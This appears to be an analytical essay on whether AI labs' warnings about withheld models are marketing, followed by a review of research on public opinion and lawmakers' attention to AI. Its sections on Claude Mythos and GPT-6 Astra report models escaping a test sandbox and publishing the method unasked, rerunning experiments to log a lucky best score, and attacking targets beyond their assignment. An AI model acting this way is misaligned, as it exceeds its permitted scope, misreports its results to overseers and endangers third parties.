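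Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI sells a competing product, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". He told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that the restricted launch of Claude Mythos was "clearly incredible marketing", and compared it to announcing that you have built a bomb and then offering people a shelter for $100 million, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). At least at first, though, the money went from Anthropic to others. DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic promised its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. But free use costs a company less than its list price, and a bank that checks its software with Mythos for free this year may pay for it next year.

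*Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more general version of the charge. It argues that people should read the documents that accompany a new model as advertising for customers and investors, without assuming that everything in them is false. Anthropic's system card only partly fits this description, though it does include an escape story that makes the model sound formidable. Testers told an early version to break out of a secure test computer. It did, and then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

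But Anthropic also described the model running about 160 extra experiments, many of them on identical code, to get a lucky measurement that it could record as a new best. And it admitted that staff had credited Mythos with major research contributions that proved smaller when colleagues checked. Advertisements seldom include such disclosures. Olson has an answer to that, since studies going back to the 1940s show that admitting weaknesses can make an argument more persuasive, especially to sceptical readers. She conceded that nobody without access to the model could tell how far Anthropic was exaggerating.

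### What the British government found

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did have access to Mythos. Its main test was a simulated attack on a corporate network, which takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to complete control and which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6. The lead came from long sequences of actions. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* points out that Mythos was roughly even with its rivals on easier, isolated tasks.

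AISI tested a newer version in the following weeks, and it finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is wide, running from about 7% to 65% for the earlier version and from about 26% to 88% for the newer one. These ranges overlap so much that the simulation alone can't establish an improvement. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack, on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because the earlier version never finished that attack.

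The results measure the model's skill more than the danger it poses. AISI told the model to attack and gave it initial access to the network. The simulated company had no security staff to stop it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended businesses, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Another outside tester tested an early version in a properly configured, up-to-date secure environment, and the model found no new way out. Many real organisations are small and badly defended, so AISI's finding is bad news for them, but it does not confirm that the model could severely damage national security.

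Gary Marcus thought that Mythos was close to the existing trend and that the alarm was misplaced. He was responding in May to a graph from METR, a non-profit that estimates the length of the tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. The graph showed Mythos completing software tasks that take people 16 hours, and some forecasters feared that the model had broken the measuring tool, according to ClawdBytes' *The Great Benchmark Freakout* (2026). Marcus objected that the graph sets a low bar by counting a model as able to do a task if it succeeds half the time, and that skill at software is weak evidence of general intelligence, according to a summary of his post in PulseAugur's *Gary Marcus*.

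AISI's work partly answers him. It requires 80% success rather than 50%, and in February it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could finish at that rate had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend. AISI would not say whether their results marked the start of a faster trend, and it had only six tasks long enough to challenge them. A program also doesn't need general intelligence to break into a network.

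Anthropic made its own estimate by dividing its models' recent rate of improvement by their earlier rate, so a result of 1 would have meant no change. The results ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where it split the data, and Anthropic warned that the score for Mythos had large error bars because few tests were hard enough for it. Mythos was therefore probably above trend, at least in hacking, though nobody can say with confidence by how much. Even on trend, it could still have been dangerous, because a doubling every 4.7 months amounts to nearly a sixfold increase in a year.

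GPT-5.5 also finished AISI's first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, matching the original Mythos about a month after Anthropic announced it. Anthropic had predicted that others would soon catch up, and on this test it was right. Catching up this quickly also means that withholding Mythos could give defenders only a short head start.

### After the announcement

Anthropic and its partners used that time to look for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May they had found more than ten thousand that they rated high or critical in severity. The company said progress now depended on how quickly people could verify and patch them. The number comes from Anthropic and the organisations it chose, and attackers cannot use every serious flaw. Still, the partners had good reason to want an accurate list, since they had to do the repairs. On 2 June, Anthropic extended access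 to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

A week later, the public could buy access to a model of the same class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5 but passes risky questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models. The versions Anthropic released in September kept the same division between public and vetted users, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*.

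As with GPT-2, a great alarm was followed by an ordinary product launch. But OpenAI eventually published the GPT-2 model it had withheld, so everyone could see how people used it. Anthropic has kept the unrestricted hacking abilities from the general public, so the lack of apparent harm since then could mean either that the precautions worked or that they were unnecessary.

The clearest harm so far came from Anthropic's own testing. On 30 July the company disclosed that three of its models, including Mythos 5, had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. These models can evidently do damage outside a simulation, but damage on this scale is far from a national emergency.

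### OpenAI's own restrictions

In the same interview with Vance, Altman said that OpenAI would err on the side of broader releases. By June, Axios reported, OpenAI was giving unrestricted access to its most cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, governments and corporate partners, much as Anthropic did. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the top grade in its scheme for rating dangerous abilities. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating, which it had never given to one of its models before.

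OpenAI restricted a feature of Astra rather than the whole model, so it could warn about Astra and sell it in the same week. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. Two days after the rating, OpenAI began to release a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, first to selected organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users and business customers.

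AISI again provided an outside check, testing a pre-release Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, without being asked, the model carried out a simulated attack on targets outside its assignment through the software they relied on. The figure for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). This is evidence that Astra is a skilled attacker and that it sometimes ignores the limits of its instructions, which makes the skill more dangerous. But because the attacks were simulated and customers get Astra with the filters on, the result neither confirms OpenAI's Critical rating nor measures the danger from the public version.

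On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters relayed the Journal's report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Because those results came from inside the company, the claim is much harder to judge than the one about Mythos.

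It would be odd, though, for a company to advertise its model by inventing a claim that it strays from its instructions. A business may be impressed by a model that is alarmingly good at finding security flaws, but it has little reason to want one that doesn't do as it is told. OpenAI also had motives for caution besides conscience, since its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

### Which claims held up

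| Model | Could it do what the company said? | Was the danger as large as stated? | Was the announcement good for business? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Yes, outside researchers found its text convincing and easy to adapt for propaganda | Apparently not for this model; OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse | It brought attention, but there were no sales to lose |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Largely; AISI confirmed it against undefended networks | Unproven; the public never got the unrestricted model | Plausible but unmeasured |
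| GPT-6 Astra | Partly; AISI showed that it could attack in simulation, not that it deserved the Critical rating | Unproven | Unmeasured; OpenAI could still sell most of the product |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Only OpenAI's internal tests bear on this | Unknown | Unmeasured; OpenAI gave up or postponed the sales |

Companies' claims about what their withheld models can do have held up better than their claims about danger. When outsiders could test a withheld model, it was roughly as capable as its maker had said, so these cases do little to support the simplest form of the marketing charge, that companies make up what their products can do. GPT-2 is the only withheld model that the public eventually got in full, and the feared misuse did not appear.

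### Does lost revenue show that a company means it?

A company that gives up money because of a warning is more likely to be sincere than one that only talks about the danger. The more it gives up, the stronger the evidence, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how much it lost by holding Mythos back.

A short delay proves little, because the publicity could be worth more than the lost sales. Anthropic's reported revenue is about $65 billion a year. If selling Mythos to everyone in April would have raised that by 10% (the percentages here are invented), the nine weeks before Fable 5 came out cost Anthropic about $1.1 billion. If the publicity raised revenue by 2% for a year, it would bring in $1.3 billion. Some customers would also have bought an older Claude model while they waited, reducing the loss. If Mythos was expensive to run, as the price of Fable 5 suggests, holding it back also left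 more computing power for other customers.

Olson noted that Anthropic's planned share sale gave it another reason to want attention. None of this shows that Anthropic acted for financial gain, since it might have expected to lose money by delaying the release and gained anyway.

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain as marketing. The company had announced no new release date, and the lost sales from an open-ended delay add up every month while the publicity fades. Investors do not seem to have been put off. The day after the shelving became public, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. The talks must have begun before the news broke, so the valuation doesn't show whether the decision helped or hurt.

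Withholding a model is a stronger sign of sincerity when a rival already offers something just as capable, because the company then loses customers and no longer looks uniquely powerful. OpenAI faced a mild version of this situation in 2019, when other groups had released language models larger than GPT-2 by the autumn. It kept to its schedule, saying it wanted to give researchers one complete example of a staged release. By then the delay added little to OpenAI's mystique, but it probably didn't prevent much misuse either.

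## How do different messages about AI change public opinion?

Companies' warnings about AI, whether sincere or self-serving, reach people who vote, buy software and answer polls, and so does the reply that AI is overhyped. Writers on both sides make confident claims about how audiences respond to these messages, and researchers have tested some of those claims.

### What a survey experiment can show

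In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different messages or, in the control group, no message, and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment means the groups should, on average, differ only in what they read. Researchers estimate a message's effect by subtracting the control group's average answer from the average answer of those who read it. If readers of an alarming article rate AI's danger at 6.3 out of 10 on average and the control group rates it at 6.0, the article raised stated concern by 0.3 points, give or take sampling error.

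That number measures what people say a few minutes after a single exposure. Outside the survey, they might skip the article, read a rebuttal the next day or forget what they read within a week. Telling a researcher that you are worried also takes much less effort than writing to a senator.

An experiment is much better than a poll at showing whether a message changes minds. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a survey analysis, found that 59.8% of people who thought current rules too lax were strongly concerned about uncontrollable AI, compared with 28.7% of those who thought the rules appropriate. Fear of losing control may make people want stricter rules, but a general distrust of technology companies could produce both opinions, and the survey can't show which explanation is right.

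### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

The distraction hypothesis is the complaint, shared by *Nature*'s editors in 2023, that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

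Participants in the control group read nothing. Everyone else read five headlines with short introductions, all on one topic: catastrophe, immediate harms or AI's benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated AI's capability to bring about each one. They were asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem, which mixes up what AI could do with what it will do. In the second experiment, participants therefore rated separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. In the third, they rated capability, likelihood and impact.

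The table shows how many points the catastrophe headlines added to or took from the average rating, compared with no headlines.

| What people rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
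| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Some of these numbers are probably noise. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, meaning that they filed their predictions before collecting the data. At the usual 5% threshold, 69 tests would produce three or four false positives on average even if no message had any effect, so they applied a stricter standard that accounts for the number of tests. Three results in the table meet it: both increases in the top row and the 0.18-point increase in the first experiment. The last is evidence against the distraction hypothesis, because people who had read about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm.

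The best evidence for distraction comes from the second experiment. After reading about catastrophe, people rated the impact of immediate harms, if they occurred, 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as critics of doomsday talk would predict. The result narrowly missed the stricter standard for statistical significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. The third experiment, which had more people and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random, did not find this drop. Its published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the change of about −0.2 to +0.4. A simple average of the two experiments gives a fall of about 0.15 points, so if extinction headlines do distract individuals, they do so only slightly.

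The study's title, introduction and discussion state outright that warnings of extinction do not distract people from immediate harms. Only the end of the results section is more cautious, reporting no consistent evidence of distraction. Emma Hoes was also cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. In the third experiment, participants in every group rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, but thought both kinds of harm would have about the same impact.

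All this counts against the distraction hypothesis as a claim about individuals, but it is much weaker evidence about institutions. Participants rated each risk separately, so someone who gave extinction a higher score could still rate biased hiring software as highly as before. But a parliamentary committee that holds ten hearings a year can't easily add an eleventh, and a newspaper has only one front page. Hoes and Gilardi also had some participants rank risks against one another, which does force a choice, but the published test of the distraction hypothesis uses the separate ratings. Someone could therefore accept all the results in the table and still believe that warnings of extinction pushed discrimination off the agenda in Brussels.

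### Which messages would make people act?

Concern about AI does not always lead to action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examines which warnings would make Americans most likely to sign a petition, contact a representative or do something similar. The paper is openly a campaigner's guide, and its lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on the risks of AI. The authors belong to the AI safety community and take extinction seriously. That is a reason to read their advice with some care, but it makes their main finding more credible, because the extinction argument that had persuaded them did worst with everyone else.

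An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), prevents people from rating every message highly.

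With these numbers, each message appeared about 3,500 times. A simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people chose it as worst from the number of times they chose it as best, then divide by its number of appearances. A message that people chose as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times would score (1,200 − 600) ÷ 3,500, or about 0.17. A score of zero means that people chose the message as best and as worst equally often.

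Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons did modestly well, while people tended to reject those about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk had the lowest score. It came last or second to last in most demographic groups and ranked no higher than fourth out of six in any group, a position it reached among people aged 18 to 24. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme would have scored about zero. A score based on only three messages can depend heavily on their wording, and the existential risk score was also based on three.

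Trippenbach and colleagues use psychology to explain the ranking. People remember information better when it relates to themselves, and most people have a job or a child in the family. They judge how common a danger is by how easily an example comes to mind. They also underestimate exponential growth, which makes a sudden leap in AI's abilities seem far-fetched, and they avoid reminders of their own death.

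The last explanation is the weakest, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also involve death, yet they did better than those about inequality. In focus groups, participants talking about children kept returning to teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, so death does not seem to put people off when they can picture it. The authors acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these mechanisms works this way for AI.

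A MaxDiff test has no control group, and its scores are relative, so existential risk could come last and still move some people to act. The test also relies on people's guesses about what would move them. Jobs scored highest, but the focus groups showed that people rarely connect a threat to their own job with politics. They tend to think it is up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues also examined behaviour outside a survey, using Google searches between August 2021 and September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. That peak was far smaller than those for "AI suicide", which followed news of three deaths: a Belgian man in 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III in 2024 and 16-year-old Adam Raine in August 2025. Searches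 for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the Raine story, then rose.

The timing suggests that a boy's death raised interest in regulation more than the most famous warning about AI ever published. But this compares a news event with a statement, and a story about a boy's death and his grieving parents would probably attract more interest than a sentence signed by professors, whatever the subject. The data also stop before 2026, so they don't cover the attack on Hugging Face or Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

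Talk of extinction looks ineffective in the message test and harmless in the headline experiments. These results can both be right because the studies measured different things. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms, and it hardly does. Trippenbach and colleagues asked what would get people to sign a petition, and extinction would do so less often than jobs. A voter can agree that AI might end the world and worry no less about deepfakes, but still do nothing until AI threatens her own job.

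Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, surveyed 400 American voters and 120 AI researchers about 18 AI risks. Both groups thought existential disasters were much less likely than economic or ethical harms, but would be more damaging if they happened.

### Articles, a lecture and expert readers

An American experiment in May 2024 tested a longer message than five headlines. People read a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI, while a control group read only a definition. The article on risks lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for jobs, health care, safety, education and the quality of life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale. The article on benefits raised them by half as much. The article on risks also increased support for federal regulation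 by 0.21 points, while the article on benefits had no significant effect on it.

These effects are larger than those earlier studies found with one-sentence messages. They may be exaggerated because the researchers dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to skim, so the people who remained in the two reading groups may have been more attentive than the control group.

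Another experiment, with 1,200 Americans, found that hopeful appeals about existential risk increased support for regulation more than fearful ones did, even though fearful appeals raised people's estimates of the danger the most. This was partly because the hopeful appeals left people more confident that regulation would work.

The longest exposure to a message about AI that anyone has measured was a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes, discussed his argument with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took questions. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after. They asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or something similarly bad if companies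 went largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Familiarity with the argument beforehand | People | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | −4 |

(One other person had heard nothing about the subject.) Newcomers' opinions changed most, as one would expect. The drop among self-described experts comes from two people out of ten, so it may mean nothing.

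This was not a survey experiment, because it had no control group. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may give the answer they think he wants, even anonymously, and here the speaker was also one of the researchers. The audience had chosen to come, and it started with far higher estimates than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. Even so, 61% of this sympathetic audience did not change their answer after an hour with one of the most committed advocates of the extinction argument, so a headline is unlikely to change anyone's views much.

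Experts may be even harder to persuade. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people who work on or study AI to rate nine statements, such as "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after a short reading. Some read a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell or one of two other alarming texts, and the rest read an ordinary magazine article about AI. None of the texts changed opinions significantly. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, which is too few to detect anything except a large change.

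Field also found that 63% of the experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to preserve itself and gain resources, or had only heard the name. Those who knew such terms tended to worry more, and Field suggests that scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. That is possible, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. And if unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, a good introduction by Russell might have had more effect.

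### How worried are people now?

Americans were uneasy about AI in the autumn of 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few people would stop AI completely, because most think the United States must compete with China and hope AI will lead to medical discoveries.

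Another poll, for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, asked about particular dangers. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the share of Americans who saw a high risk of each: 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for the loss of many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions, 54% for greater inequality and 33% for human extinction. The order is similar to that in the experiments. Although extinction ranked last, it is remarkable that a third of Americans see a high risk of it.

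Most people also want more rules. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, while 8% said it had done too much, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. But in May 2026, two-thirds of Americans surveyed by CBS News (2026) said government policy would probably or certainly fail to make sure AI is used appropriately.

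Growth in concern is harder to measure because pollsters change their questions. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down in July 2023, in a survey for a think tank that favours caution. That figure is not directly comparable with the 64% of adults who said in 2026 that AI was developing too fast, because both the question and the group surveyed were different. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* offers a better comparison. In December 2025, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years earlier. Each poll had a margin of error of about 3 points, so the increase is probably real.

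The wording of a poll question can affect the results more than two years of news about AI. *What Do People Really Think About AI?* compares two polls from 2025. Ipsos asked whether "products and services using artificial intelligence" had more benefits than drawbacks, and Americans split almost evenly. Pew asked whether they felt more concerned or more excited, and far more were concerned. The Ipsos question brings to mind everyday tools such as navigation apps, while the Pew question may bring to mind the future of humanity. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) also found mixed views in an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, with results much like those of its 2022 survey.

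None of these figures measures salience, because the pollsters brought up AI themselves, and people can be very worried about something they seldom think about. A politician who reads that 65% want more regulation can't tell how many of them would change their vote over it. Trippenbach and colleagues drew on a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. AI may have risen since then, because data centres have become an issue in the American midterm elections.

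### Have the warnings hurt AI's image?

Michael Serazio and others argue that alarming statements by AI companies are advertising. If so, the general public has not responded favorably. In the ABC poll, 57% called AI bad for society. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI research was causing unintended consequences.

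The experiments make it plausible that warnings contributed to this. Reading one article about risks made people's expectations more negative, and the effect was twice as large as that of an article about benefits. But readers did not think the article came from an AI company, and nobody seems to have tested whether a warning works differently when it comes from someone selling the product. People might find such a warning more believable because it goes against the seller's interests, or they might dismiss it as a stunt. People are suspicious of the companies. When CBS News asked in May 2026 why AI developers encourage people to use AI, large majorities chose gaining power and replacing human workers, while smaller majorities chose scientific advances and making life easier.

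Many things besides the dramatic warnings of 2026 could have damaged AI's reputation, including the teenagers' suicides, layoffs, data centres and the July attack on Hugging Face. Worry was also rising before those warnings, as the Fox News figures show. And companies do not mostly appear in the news as predicting disaster. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that coverage in three leading American newspapers was generally cautious, but more positive when only developers or sellers were discussing their own tools.

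Hacking and lost jobs are the dangers that most people rate as high, and AI executives have talked about both. If executives' warnings hurt the industry's image, the ones about hacking and jobs probably did more damage than the ones about extinction. It is less clear that a bad image hurts the companies much. In the ABC poll, half of Americans said that AI was good for them personally, although most thought it bad for society, and people who hold both opinions can keep paying for a subscription.

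### The message that nobody has tested

No published experiment appears to have tested how telling the public that AI is overhyped affects their concern about it or their support for regulation. The central claim about dismissing AI as hype is that it makes people think less is at stake and so weakens demand for oversight. So neither this claim nor the reply that debunking makes people more alert has been tested on the public.

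The closest experiment is *The hype effect*, in which 622 Americans each watched one of ten video segments about self-driving cars or finance. The segments varied in how exaggerated they were and in whether the outcome was good or bad. The study was designed to test how hype affects the credibility of scientists and journalists, not public opinion about AI. None of the viewers heard a critic say that the exaggerated claims were false.

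Indirect evidence suggests that reassuring messages about AI sometimes weaken support for regulation, but not always. The mock article on AI's benefits made readers more optimistic without making them want less regulation. In a separate experiment about AI's effect on the environment, however, good news lowered support for regulation. In the Annenberg survey, 83% of those who expected AI's impact to be very negative said that the government had done too little, but so did 43% of those who expected it to be very positive.

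These clues are about people who feel good about AI, but someone who thinks it is overhyped may not. Unlike an optimist, a reader of Emily Bender may believe that the technology doesn't work and that hospitals and schools should be stopped from buying it. A proper test would have to separate the different meanings of "overhyped", for example by telling one group that the products fail, another that the danger of extinction is invented, and a third that extinction is unlikely but present harms are serious.

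In the United States, a gap between the parties has appeared in views of whether AI threatens human existence. In July 2023, Axios reported that three in four Democrats and three in four Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In the ABC poll of October 2026, 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, but only 24% of Republicans did. The questions differ, so the levels are not comparable, but only the later poll shows a partisan gap. Republicans may have been persuaded by President Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH. They may also simply feel safer with their own party in charge. These polls are not a controlled experiment, so they cannot separate the two explanations.

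## What makes lawmakers pay attention to AI?

About two-thirds of Americans say the government has done too little to regulate AI, but public opinion doesn't change policy until lawmakers take up the issue. Political scientists use the term "agenda-setting" for the process that determines which issues get lawmakers' attention. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) applies a common account of this process to AI. The account, called the multiple streams framework, treats problems, solutions and politics as mostly separate streams. Specialists work on proposals for years, usually out of public view, while the public mood, pressure groups and the party in power determine which proposals have a chance. An issue gets onto the agenda when someone already promoting a solution connects it to a problem that people have just noticed.

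A focusing event is a sudden, visible incident that makes people notice a problem. The suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots may have been focusing events, since searches about AI regulation rose after the best-known case. A bill that appears soon after an incident may be much older than the incident, because people keep solutions ready and wait for a suitable problem.

Schiff studied 63 federal documents on AI strategy from 2016 to 2020. The documents often mentioned ethics in general terms, but the events and statistics they cited overwhelmingly concerned economic benefits or rivalry with other countries. Officials had examples of harm available, such as the 2018 Gender Shades study of biased facial recognition.

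### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

The strongest evidence about what catches lawmakers' attention comes from a field experiment, which tests people during their ordinary work. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). Each office received one of six messages at random. Each message offered a story, expert information or, as the control, background on the think tank, and presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics.

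Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for a webinar on AI policy that December, or attended it. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit.

Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control and stories raised it by 34%, but the gap between the two is too small to show that stories work better. Legislators were as interested in ethics as in economic competition, regardless of party. Offices engaged more in states whose legislatures have longer sessions and more staff, and in states with little experience of AI legislation.

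Schiff and Schiff give only these relative increases in their summaries, and a 34% increase on a small number is still small. Each of the three groups had about 2,400 offices. If 5% of the control group engaged (a hypothetical rate), that would be about 120 offices, and the stories would have added about 40 more. At 2%, they would have added about 16. The true rate was probably low. When the researchers later emailed the legislators a survey, about 2% answered, although a survey takes more effort than a click.

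The Williams story is relevant to the dispute about hype because the facial recognition software in it did not work. It was part of a set of ethical messages that engaged legislators as much as the messages about competition did, so legislators do not necessarily ignore news of a defective product. But the experiment took place a year before ChatGPT's release, and it did not test how legislators respond to claims that AI is overhyped or that it could cause extinction. It also measured clicks rather than votes.

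### Does Congress follow the public?

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) examined whether public discussion changes what politicians talk about over months and years, which an experiment on a single email can't show. He collected 4.9 million Twitter posts from the public with the tag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence, all from January 2017 to December 2019. He then used keyword lists to count the messages about ethics, innovation or international competition. One message could count under more than one heading.

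For the first of his two estimates of influence, Schiff compared how much the public and members of Congress posted about AI in the same week, after allowing for trends. In weeks when public posting was one standard deviation higher, members of Congress posted about AI 22% more than average. When Congress posted more, the public's posts rose by only about 2%.

Posts in the same week cannot show who spoke first, so he also used a model with time lags:

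Congress this week = a + b₁ × Congress last week + b₂ × Congress two weeks ago + c₁ × public last week + c₂ × public two weeks ago + d₁ × *Times* last week + d₂ × *Times* two weeks ago + error

The b terms capture the effect of Congress's own past attention to AI. The c terms capture whether the public's earlier posts help predict Congress's attention beyond that, which would mean the public leads. The posts did help, and they explained about 9 to 10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI. A similar equation for the public showed no such influence from Congress.

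The results from the same-week comparison differed by subject.

| Subject | Posts by Congress in an average week | Increase when the public posts more | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 6.66 | 22% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 20% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 13% | 0.149 |
| International competition | 0.81 | 4% | 0.733 |

The public seemed to lead Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but not on ethics. This may be because only 5% of the public's posts tagged #AI discussed ethics, compared with 28% of Congress's posts about AI. Over the three years, the share of Congress's AI posts that discussed ethics grew from almost none to about half, while the public's share grew only from 5 or 6% to 8%. Members of Congress must have picked up much of their interest in ethics elsewhere, perhaps from the academics and campaigners who specialise in it. Schiff also suggests that policymakers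 may listen to the public only when it talks about the economic side of AI.

Another possible explanation is that there was too little data, with only two posts a week. The published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −5% to +31% for the ethics result. That range includes the 20% that Schiff found for innovation, so the study does not show that Congress ignores the public on ethics.

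It also doesn't prove that the public influenced Congress on anything. A new product or a scandal could have prompted both to post, with the public posting slightly sooner. For this reason, Schiff warns against reading his results as firmly causal. His data also end three years before ChatGPT's release, at a time when very few members of Congress said anything about AI.

### What divides the parties

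Lawmakers who take up AI may agree that it is a problem and still fail to agree on a law. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, combines the follow-up survey of state legislators with a close study of four laws to look for "partisan triggers", which can turn a new issue into a fight between the parties. A trigger may come from how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who speaks for the bill, or which older policy area they attach it to.

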